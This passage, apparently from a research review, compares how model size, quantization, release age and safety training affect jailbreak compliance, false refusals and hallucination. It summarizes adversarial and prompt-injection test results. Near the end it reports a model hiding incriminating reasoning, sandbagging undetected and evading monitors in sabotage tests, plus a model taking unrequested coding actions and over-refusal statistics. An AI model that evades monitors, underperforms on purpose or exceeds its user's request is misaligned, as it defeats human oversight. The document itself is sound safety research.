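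The judge was least reliable on the weakest models. One person rechecked about 80 replies per model. Their agreement with the judge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B to 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. On adversarial prompts, 31% of the smallest model's replies were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer, and a judge can easily mistake a muddled reply containing some alarming words for compliance.

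The last column of the table shows the results under the worst-case assumption that the judge wrongly counted every incoherent reply as compliance. That assumption is too harsh, but it shows which results are fragile. Qwen2.5-0.5B drops to 39.7% and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.9%, almost no gap despite a fourteenfold difference in size. A large gap remains between the six compressed models and the six hosted ones. Without Phi-3.5-mini, the compressed models average about 40%, compared with 16% for the hosted models. But Pal's design cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of how the models were run. Running the same model both compressed and hosted would have helped to distinguish them.

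Two models also break the trend. Phi-3.5-mini complied with less than half as many adversarial requests as Llama-3.2-3B, which is nearly the same size. Pal writes that this difference does not hold after correcting for incoherent replies, but the corrected rates are still 16% for Phi and 36% for Llama. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that Phi always picked its most probable next word, while Llama chose with some randomness.

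Mixtral, with 47 billion parameters, did much worse than the 70-billion-parameter models. Its age may matter more than its size, since it was the oldest of the twelve models tested. Its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only about 13 billion parameters per token, might explain the result, but DeepSeek-V3 has the same kind of design and was among the safest models.

### Studies that found little effect of size

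*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 33 models with 18 methods of eliciting harmful answers. Within six model families, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the researchers found no correlation between a model's size and its resistance to these methods. Resistance varied widely between families, and they concluded that training data and training techniques matter far more than size.

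Their scoring suits this comparison well because it counts a reply as compliance if the model clearly attempts the harmful task, even if the result would not work. A model therefore doesn't look safer just because it is less capable. Copyright requests were an exception, since a reply counted only if it contained the protected text. The largest models complied with those requests more often, probably because the smaller ones could not reproduce the text.

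Pal suggests that the two studies differ partly because most of the HarmBench models were larger than the small models in the newer study. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5's compliance with adversarial prompts fell from 51.2% at 7 billion parameters to 12.6% at 72 billion, over almost exactly the range where Mazeika and colleagues found no trend. The studies also used different adversarial prompts and models, and HarmBench fixed the method for selecting words in the models' output. Pal also cites a study of DeepSeek's distilled models in which compliance with one type of adversarial prompt rose with size, from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.

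*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of small models, covers 59 models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. The first version, from 2025, covered 63. Each model received 70 harmful questions in plain words and in eleven adversarial forms. Averaged over all twelve forms, 61% of the models complied more than 40% of the time. More than a third of the models complied with over half of the plain questions.

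Small models as a group are therefore often poorly protected, but within this group size had almost no correlation with average compliance (+0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Phi-3.5-mini's advantage also nearly disappeared in these tests, which turned off random word choice for every model. Phi complied 36% of the time on average and Llama-3.2-3B 39%.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models from several countries. The table shows results for five of them, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on OR-Bench, which contains harmful requests as well as harmless ones that look dangerous.

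| Model | False refusals | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Models of nearly the same size gave unsafe answers to between 0% and almost 30% of the harmful requests. Across all 21 models, the rate of unsafe answers was uncorrelated with the rate of false refusals, so the safer models were not simply refusing more of everything. Airavata did badly on both measures.

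Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's tendencies depend more on its developer than on its size. The Llama models they compared rarely gave unsafe answers but refused many harmless requests, while the Qwen models refused few. Their test of this pattern did not reach statistical significance (p = 0.07 for false refusals and 0.14 for unsafe answers) because it included only a few models from each family. The Llama models also had nearly the same number of parameters, so the comparison is better evidence that developers differ than that size has no effect.

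### Recognizing harm and following the prompt

A more capable model should be better at recognizing a harmful request, and some of Wang and colleagues' results fit this. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, complied with fewer plain harmful questions (a correlation of −0.71). In the StableLM family, two versions with 1.6 billion parameters complied with 76% and 61% of the plain questions, while the 12-billion-parameter version complied with 19%. But developers who build more capable models may also put more work into safety training, so greater capability may not be the cause.

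Ability had the opposite effect for two of the more elaborate types of adversarial prompt. Models with higher MMLU scores complied with these more often, with correlations of +0.54 and +0.55. A complicated prompt can mislead a model only if the model can follow it, and many tiny models can't. MobiLlama-1B, for example, complied with 64% of plain harmful questions but only 9% of those in one elaborate form. Wang and colleagues measured the relevance of the replies and found that the model families with this pattern often wrote about something else.

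A very small model can therefore look safe on an adversarial test because it did not understand the questions. Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 complied 20% of the time on average, compared with 39% for the 1-billion-parameter version. The smaller version is unlikely to have better safeguards. Among somewhat more capable models, the two effects of ability may cancel out, which would help explain why size and average compliance were almost unrelated.

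For more direct evidence, Pal used a simple classifier to separate the internal activity that goes with refusing from the activity that goes with complying in two models. When the requests became adversarial, the distance between the two groups fell from 6.8 to 4.0 standard deviations in Phi-3.5-mini. In the smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, it fell from 1.6 to 0.4, which left the groups almost completely mixed. This would happen if the smaller model could not tell the requests apart, or if it could but had not been trained to act on the difference.

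### What a thousand training examples changed

Retraining a small model without enlarging it is a better test of whether ability or training is to blame. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, did this with Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 at 7 and 72 billion. Their experiment with preference tuning had four steps:

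1. They gave each model thousands of harmful requests, many in adversarial form, and kept those that it answered unsafely.
2. They paired each unsafe answer with a safe response to the same request from another company's model.
3. They trained the model to prefer the safe response.
4. They tested it on subjects and types of adversarial prompt that were absent from the training data.

Before this training, the larger models were significantly safer on the two harder tests. After training on 1,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The four models improved most within the first 2,000 examples, though Qwen-2.5-7B improved more slowly. Even the longest of the main training runs would have cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

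A thousand examples cannot have taught the small Llama much about what is harmful. It must already have been able to recognize most of these requests, but it had lacked training to refuse them when they came in adversarial form. Similarly, the tuned Gemma model in Son and colleagues' experiment still held facts that it had learned to withhold. The small Llama's rate of false refusals stayed roughly stable at this stage, so it had not merely started to refuse everything. That rate rose to 35% on one set of harmless requests, and 70% on a harder set, only when the researchers went on to train the model with 50,000 examples.

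Training also seems to affect safeguards in other experiments that hold model size constant. MiniCPM, a 2-billion-parameter model, complied with 19% of Wang and colleagues' plain harmful questions after supervised fine-tuning and 46% after further preference tuning. The researchers suspect that preference tuning rewards helpfulness and includes too few examples of refusing.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs, can have a similar effect. DeepSeek made some of its small models by training Qwen maths models on reasoning written by its large R1 model. The 1.5-billion-parameter version complied with 27% of the plain questions and the 7-billion-parameter version with 51%. Two other distilled models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on reasoning that covered safety, complied only 7% and 2% of the time across all twelve forms of the questions. The DeepSeek-R1-7B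 in the 21-model audit is presumably the same 7-billion-parameter model, in which case its 29.7% reflects its training data rather than its size.

Even models much smaller than the 8-billion-parameter Llama can learn to refuse more often. Wang and colleagues trained three poorly protected models, with 0.5, 1.6 and 4 billion parameters, on a changing set of adversarial prompts. Average compliance fell from 58% to 10%, but the training gave almost no protection against one very different type of adversarial prompt. A model that also refused harmless requests could reach 10%, so the figure alone does not show that the models got better at recognizing harm.

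Size seems to affect how much a model gains from safety training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) first tested models without such training on simple classification tasks such as recognizing spam. Larger models were not consistently harder to mislead, and on the spam task one was easier to mislead than a model over fifty times smaller. When they then trained the models on adversarial examples, larger models learned more from each example, but smaller ones improved more for the same amount of computation.

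Howe and colleagues also tested chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had received safety training from their developer. These did become steadily more resistant with size. Even without adversarial wording, the 0.5-billion-parameter version refused only 56% of harmful requests, while the 14-billion-parameter version refused 98%. The researchers attribute this to larger models learning faster from safety training.

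If they are right, a developer who gives every model in a family the same safety data will get weaker safeguards in the small ones, but can make up at least some of the difference with more or better examples. This would explain why size matters within some families and why a well-trained small model can be safer than a large one from another company.

Llama responded much better than Qwen to the same kind of training. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues looked for a reason in the developers' technical reports and found none. Both model families had been trained on at least 15 trillion tokens and had already had a round of preference tuning.

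### Compressed copies

People who run a model on a phone or laptop usually use a compressed copy. Quantization, the most common form of compression, rounds each parameter to one of a few values (sixteen in a 4-bit copy). A 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the space and is nearly as capable as the original, so users may assume that its safeguards are intact too.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports tests of 51 combinations of model and storage format. In ten of them, the share of harmful requests refused fell by 11 to 68 percentage points, although the quality of ordinary output held up or dropped only slightly. Llama-3.2-1B lost 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. The 3-billion-parameter version lost 23 and 21 points, and Mistral-7B lost 16 and 12. Smaller models may therefore be more vulnerable to these methods,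 though three models are too few to establish a trend. Under a third 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points in all six models tested.

Compression can also make a model refuse more often. In a controlled comparison, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of one set of adversarial prompts at full precision and 34.8% in a 4-bit copy. The copy also refused more harmless requests with similar wording, so it was not better at recognizing harm. On a different adversarial test, Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rose from 18.0% to 24.2% in the 4-bit copy. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change, and neither did any of the 8-bit copies.

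To find out why the effects differed, Kaya altered the rounding errors. Scrambled errors of the same overall size had almost no effect on average. Reversing the real errors reversed the estimated effect, and halving them in Llama roughly halved it. The change in behaviour therefore depends on exactly how a program rounds the parameters, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently. This may be why Wang and colleagues found that AWQ copies of Qwen2.5 models resisted adversarial prompts slightly better than the originals, while Kadadekar found that an AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B had lower quality and refused less often.

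An average across models can hide large changes in individual ones. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), the average rate of false refusals was 18.6% at 16-bit precision and 19.1% at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, sensibly recommend testing the version that people will run.

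Compression probably does not account for most of the gap between Pal's small and large models. The compressed Llama-3.2-1B complied with only 16% of plain requests, so it can hardly have suffered a loss as large as the 62 and 68 points that Kadadekar measured. Kaya found shifts of at most about 10 points for ordinary 4-bit copies on adversarial prompts, and the largest shift made the model safer. But Pal used yet another 4-bit format, and its effect on these models has not been tested.

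### Filters on the user's own machine

A company that hosts a model can check requests and replies with separate classifiers, as Anthropic does for Fable 5. A phone has less memory and processing power, so any filter that runs on it has to be small too. Wang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3-1B, a filter with about a billion parameters, on all 59 small models in their study. It roughly halved compliance with most types of adversarial prompt but made almost no difference for one type.

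Small filters are also easier to mislead than large ones. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) compares filters of about 1 billion parameters or fewer with 8-billion-parameter versions from the same three families. The smaller filters failed 6 to 7 points more often on average across six test settings.

People who download an open-weight model can run it without any filter, whether it has 1 billion parameters or 70 billion. Whether a model has a filter therefore depends on where it runs, and small models lack filters more often because more people can run them at home.

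The harm an unfiltered small model can do also depends on what it can write. Wang and colleagues found that the unsafe replies of most of the weakest model families were highly repetitive. One TinyLlama model, asked how to hurt someone, kept repeating the same generic phrases. Small models also store fewer facts, so their instructions are more likely to be wrong. But missing facts offer little protection if the model can search the web, because it can look them up.

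## Whether older models are less factual and less well protected

Mixtral, the oldest of the twelve models in Pal's tests, complied with more than twice as many adversarial requests as Llama-3.1-70B, a newer and somewhat larger model. Many people expect older models to have weaker safeguards and make more factual errors. Such differences can arise because developers change their data, training and filters between releases. Age alone doesn't cause them, because a model's parameters stay the same unless someone retrains it.

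In most recent comparisons, the newer model is more factual and better protected. There are exceptions, and several of the tests use prompts that put older models at a disadvantage.

### Three versions of GPT-5

The simplest way to compare releases is to run one company's successive models on the same prompts. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5.2 with its two predecessors. As in its tests of GPT-5, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and graded the answers with a model that had web access.

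The first two columns of results below come from the news site Aigazine. The last column comes from Mashable, as reported in a blog post, *GPT‑5.2* (2025). That column appears to show rates without web browsing, since the post adds that GPT-5.2's rate drops when browsing is on.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Hallucination rate, apparently without browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
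| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

In the last column, each release did better than the one before. In the other two columns, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 did better than both. In the system card, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. Aigazine's figures imply a drop of about a third from GPT-5.1 but only a fifth from GPT-5, so using GPT-5.1 as the baseline made the progress look larger.

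Results from different system cards can't be combined into a longer trend. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, published at the launch of GPT-5, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect. Four months later, the figure for the same model was 1.1%, yet its share of responses with a major error had risen from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI had most likely changed the prompts or the grading. Comparing the original 4.5% with GPT-5.2's 0.8% would suggest a more than fivefold improvement, most of which is not due to differences between the models.

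The chart also shows that o3 was hardly better than GPT-4o, though it came out almost a year later. GPT-4o made incorrect claims 12.9% of the time and o3 12.7%.

### A rising hallucination rate with fewer wrong answers

AA-Omniscience allows comparison over a longer period because Artificial Analysis kept the first version of its questions until October 2026. The table shows results per 100 questions for four OpenAI models.

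| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 58 | about 39 | about 3 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 62 | about 19 | about 19 | 51% |

Artificial Analysis (2026) published hallucination rates for Sol and Astra at maximum reasoning effort and reported that Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher. The numbers of correct answers for both models are estimates based on Astra's net score, which Artificial Analysis put at 44 for its best setting. GPT-5.5's accuracy also comes from Artificial Analysis, but its hallucination rate is the second-hand figure from arrowtsx.dev.

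GPT-5.5 gave about 12 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than GPT-5, although the hallucination rate alone makes OpenAI's models look steadily worse until September 2026. GPT-5.5 knew more, so it had fewer questions left to get wrong, but it guessed on a larger share of those.

Astra is the only one of the four that was much better than its predecessor at not answering when it lacked the answer. It declined or only partly answered about 16 more questions in every 100 than Sol, yet its accuracy was 4 points higher. Had it guessed on those questions, it would have got some right by luck, so the 4-point gain probably understates how much more factual knowledge it has.

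A newer model can also give more wrong answers than an older one. Mythos 5.1 gave more than Mythos 5, and Mythos 5 gave more than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on most of Anthropic's factual tests. This is consistent with reports that Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, hallucinates more than Opus 4.8. AA-Omniscience is a poor way to check those reports because Opus 4.8 answered some of the questions in Fable 5's place.

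### Tests built from earlier models' errors

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another comparison of Sol and Astra, using anonymized conversations in which users of earlier OpenAI models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI had both models respond to these conversations, then measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than Sol on both measures, especially at the lowest reasoning settings.

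A test built from questions that an older model got wrong can make a newer model look better when it is not. Suppose an old and a new model each get 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong, but only 20 of those questions are the same. If a tester gives both models the 100 questions that the old model got wrong, the old model may fail all 100 again, while the new one fails 20. The new model appears to make one-fifth as many errors, although both have an error rate of 10% on the full set. A test built from the new model's errors would give the opposite result.

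The bias is probably much smaller. The flagged errors came from users of several earlier models, and a model does not repeat every mistake. If most of the errors came from models older than Sol, the comparison between Sol and Astra is reasonably fair. OpenAI could remove the bias by adding conversations in which users flagged errors in Astra's responses, and running Sol on those too. OpenAI also warns of a separate problem, that error rates on the flagged conversations are far higher than in ordinary use.

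Another OpenAI test does not depend on earlier errors. It gave the models a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool was not working. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol left the tool failure out of its final message ten times as often as Astra did. Together with the AA-Omniscience results, this is good evidence that Astra is better than Sol at admitting what it cannot do or does not know.

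### How long published weaknesses last

All these comparisons involve one or two companies. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) covers a wider range of models and weaknesses. The two Stanford researchers chose 50 widely cited findings from late 2022 to late 2025 and tested whether each still held in 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026.

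For each finding, they repeated the original experiment on the newer models and fitted a trend line to the results by release date. They then divided the effect the line gave for 30 September 2026 by the effect in the original paper. A ratio of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was in the original paper, and 0 means it has disappeared. They called a finding "expired" if the ratio was 0.2 or less.

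| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing references, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing names of software packages, hallucinating in specialist subjects, complying with adversarial prompts |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | See below |

The three effects that grew stronger were:

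- Models that judge other models' work favour their own output.
- Models give more praise to something when the user has said that they like it.
- When asked for random numbers, models choose some much more often than others.

Two of these matter for factual reliability. A model may agree with a weak argument even when the user asks for an honest opinion. Many tests of factual errors also use a model as the grader, so if models increasingly favour their own output, a company that grades its new model with a closely related one could overstate its progress.

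Vladimir Gubailovsky reports in the Russian magazine TechInsider (2026) that the expired findings held for about 16 months on average. Models stopped reasoning at excessive length about simple arithmetic a month and a half after researchers described the problem. A tendency to portray Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

These results support the belief that older models are less reliable, but they are biased. Researchers publish weaknesses they notice in the models available at the time, so a list of findings that ends in 2025 cannot include a weakness that first appeared in 2026. The study therefore shows that most known weaknesses fade, not that newer models have fewer weaknesses in total. The trend lines also combine large and small models, so an effect can count as expired while remaining strong in some of them.

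### Invented references

Invented references are the clearest example of a factual error that has become less common. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a reference. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, Turner (2026) notes that the rate in the best current models is at or close to zero. The "expired" label alone would be weak evidence of the decline, because it would allow a rate of up to 11% if the researchers measured the effect as the share of invented references.

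That result applies to short literature reviews on the topics Walters and Wilder chose. On the harder research questions in *HalluHard*, 28% of GPT-5.2's claims had a wrong reference when it could not search. GPT-5.2 is almost a year old, so newer models may do better on these questions too, but a weakness can stop showing up on easy prompts before it does on hard ones.

The number of invented references in published research has meanwhile risen sharply. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist. These references were most common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in papers whose style suggested AI assistance.

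The two studies are compatible. Papers from 2025 could not have used models from 2026, and some of their authors will have used free or outdated ones. The total number of invented references also depends on how many people use the models. If the share of invented references fell from 55% to 1% while the number of references that models write grew a hundredfold, models would produce almost twice as many invented references as before.

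### New studies of old models

Research on language models often describes models that most people have stopped using. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the results appeared online. The share of these publications that tested models at least a year old rose from 16% in 2023 to 69% in 2026.

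So when a typical comparison is published, its model is already about as old as the findings that Queen and Zou classed as expired were, on average, when they expired. Turner cites an April 2026 paper in *PLOS One* which concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain exam questions. The only AI it tested was GPT-4o, from 2024. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes a study of models such as GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, which found that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards.

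Such results can be accurate about the models tested, but applying them to current models is a mistake. It usually makes current models look worse than they are, although for the three effects that grew stronger, it would make them look better than they are.

### Harmful requests and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also tested how safely Astra responds to difficult requests based on real conversations, again chosen because existing models had handled them badly. Astra responded at least as safely as Sol across these evaluations, and it was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings. Greater caution alone would have made Astra handle harmless requests worse, so these results suggest better judgement. OpenAI ran the tests without its outside filters, so the improvement came from the model itself.

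OpenAI assembled a fixed set of adversarial prompts on biology, violence and computer security. Other AI models wrote the prompts, with instructions to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its adversarial tests on computer security, while Sol refused 59%. Astra therefore failed to refuse about a fifth as many requests as Sol (8.5% compared with 41%).

OpenAI says that low scores for Sol and GPT-5.5 are to be expected, because the prompts targeted earlier models. The test of flagged errors has the same bias. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that played no part in Astra's training, which helps check whether Astra had merely learned to recognize one attacker's style. This does not remove the bias, however, because that attacker also targeted earlier models.

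A separate test reduces the problem by letting the attackers adapt. They talk with the model and change their approach in response to its answers, so each model faces prompts written for it. OpenAI counts a model as successful against a given number of attacks only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is as strict as the scoring in Humanity's First Exam. A model that resisted 99% of independent attacks would withstand a series of 100 only 37% of the time. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, and the attackers were quite different from those used in its training.

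The company Gray Swan tested a related weakness, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping that a model working for another person will obey them. It used 1,810 attacks collected in competitions up to April 2026. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance of at least one attack succeeding was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. This is the most independent of the comparisons, but Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled, and OpenAI does not say whether Sol had them too.

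Queen and Zou found the same pattern in other developers' models. Compliance with adversarial prompts was one of the effects that had weakened but not disappeared. However, Queen and Zou took their prompts from published papers, and developers have had years to train against those prompts.

All of this evidence favours the newer models, so the improvement is very probably real, but its size is uncertain. A fairer measurement would give attackers with no experience of either model equal time with each.

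### Where newer models are harder to protect

The amount of harm a model can do also changes between releases. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level in computer security, meaning it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A failure rate of 8.5% in such a model may be more dangerous than a rate of 41% in a weaker one.

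Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. Some of OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra could control this text better than Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. So although Astra's safety training is better than Sol's, one of the outside safeguards works less well on it.

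OpenAI found that in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what the user wanted, for instance by taking actions nobody had requested, though it rarely did so.

### What else changes between releases

One model name can cover several versions. A study reported by VentureBeat in 2023 found that between March and June of that year, GPT-4's success rate at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while its resistance to adversarial prompts improved. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that the model's behaviour had changed but that they saw no evidence of lost ability, since slightly different prompts could still bring it out. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for Sol and other earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

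Newer models are often larger, so it is hard to separate the effects of age and size. Cases where the newer model is smaller are more informative. Liquid AI's LFM3 gave far fewer wrong answers than the company's older, larger LFM2.5-2.6B. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models, but GPT-5.6 Luna is presumably smaller than GPT-5.5. On HealthBench Professional, which grades responses to clinicians, Luna scored 55.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 51.8. On the original HealthBench, however, Luna scored slightly lower, at 55.8 to GPT-5.5's 56.5. Better training can evidently make up for smaller size, though not on every test.

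Older models also have an earlier knowledge cut-off, the date at which their training text ends. If they abstain on questions about later events, they lose accuracy points only because of that date. Testers can avoid this by asking only about facts from before both models' cut-offs. An older model with a search tool can usually look up newer facts.

The reasoning effort used in testing can distort a comparison between models in either direction. OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest setting, because most people use it, and its capability tests at the highest. Artificial Analysis compared Sol and Astra at maximum effort. Since OpenAI found the largest gains in factual accuracy at low settings, that comparison may understate the improvement for ordinary users. Comparing an old model at low effort with a new one at high effort would probably exaggerate it.

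Filters outside the model make safeguards harder to compare. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI concentrated on strengthening its filters, while for Astra it invested more in the model's own training. A test without filters therefore leaves out much of the protection Sol had in ChatGPT, and makes the improvement from Sol to Astra look larger than it was for customers. A company can also add its latest filters to an older model it still hosts, but not to an open-weight model on someone else's computer. That model keeps the safety training it had when it was downloaded unless its owner retrains it.
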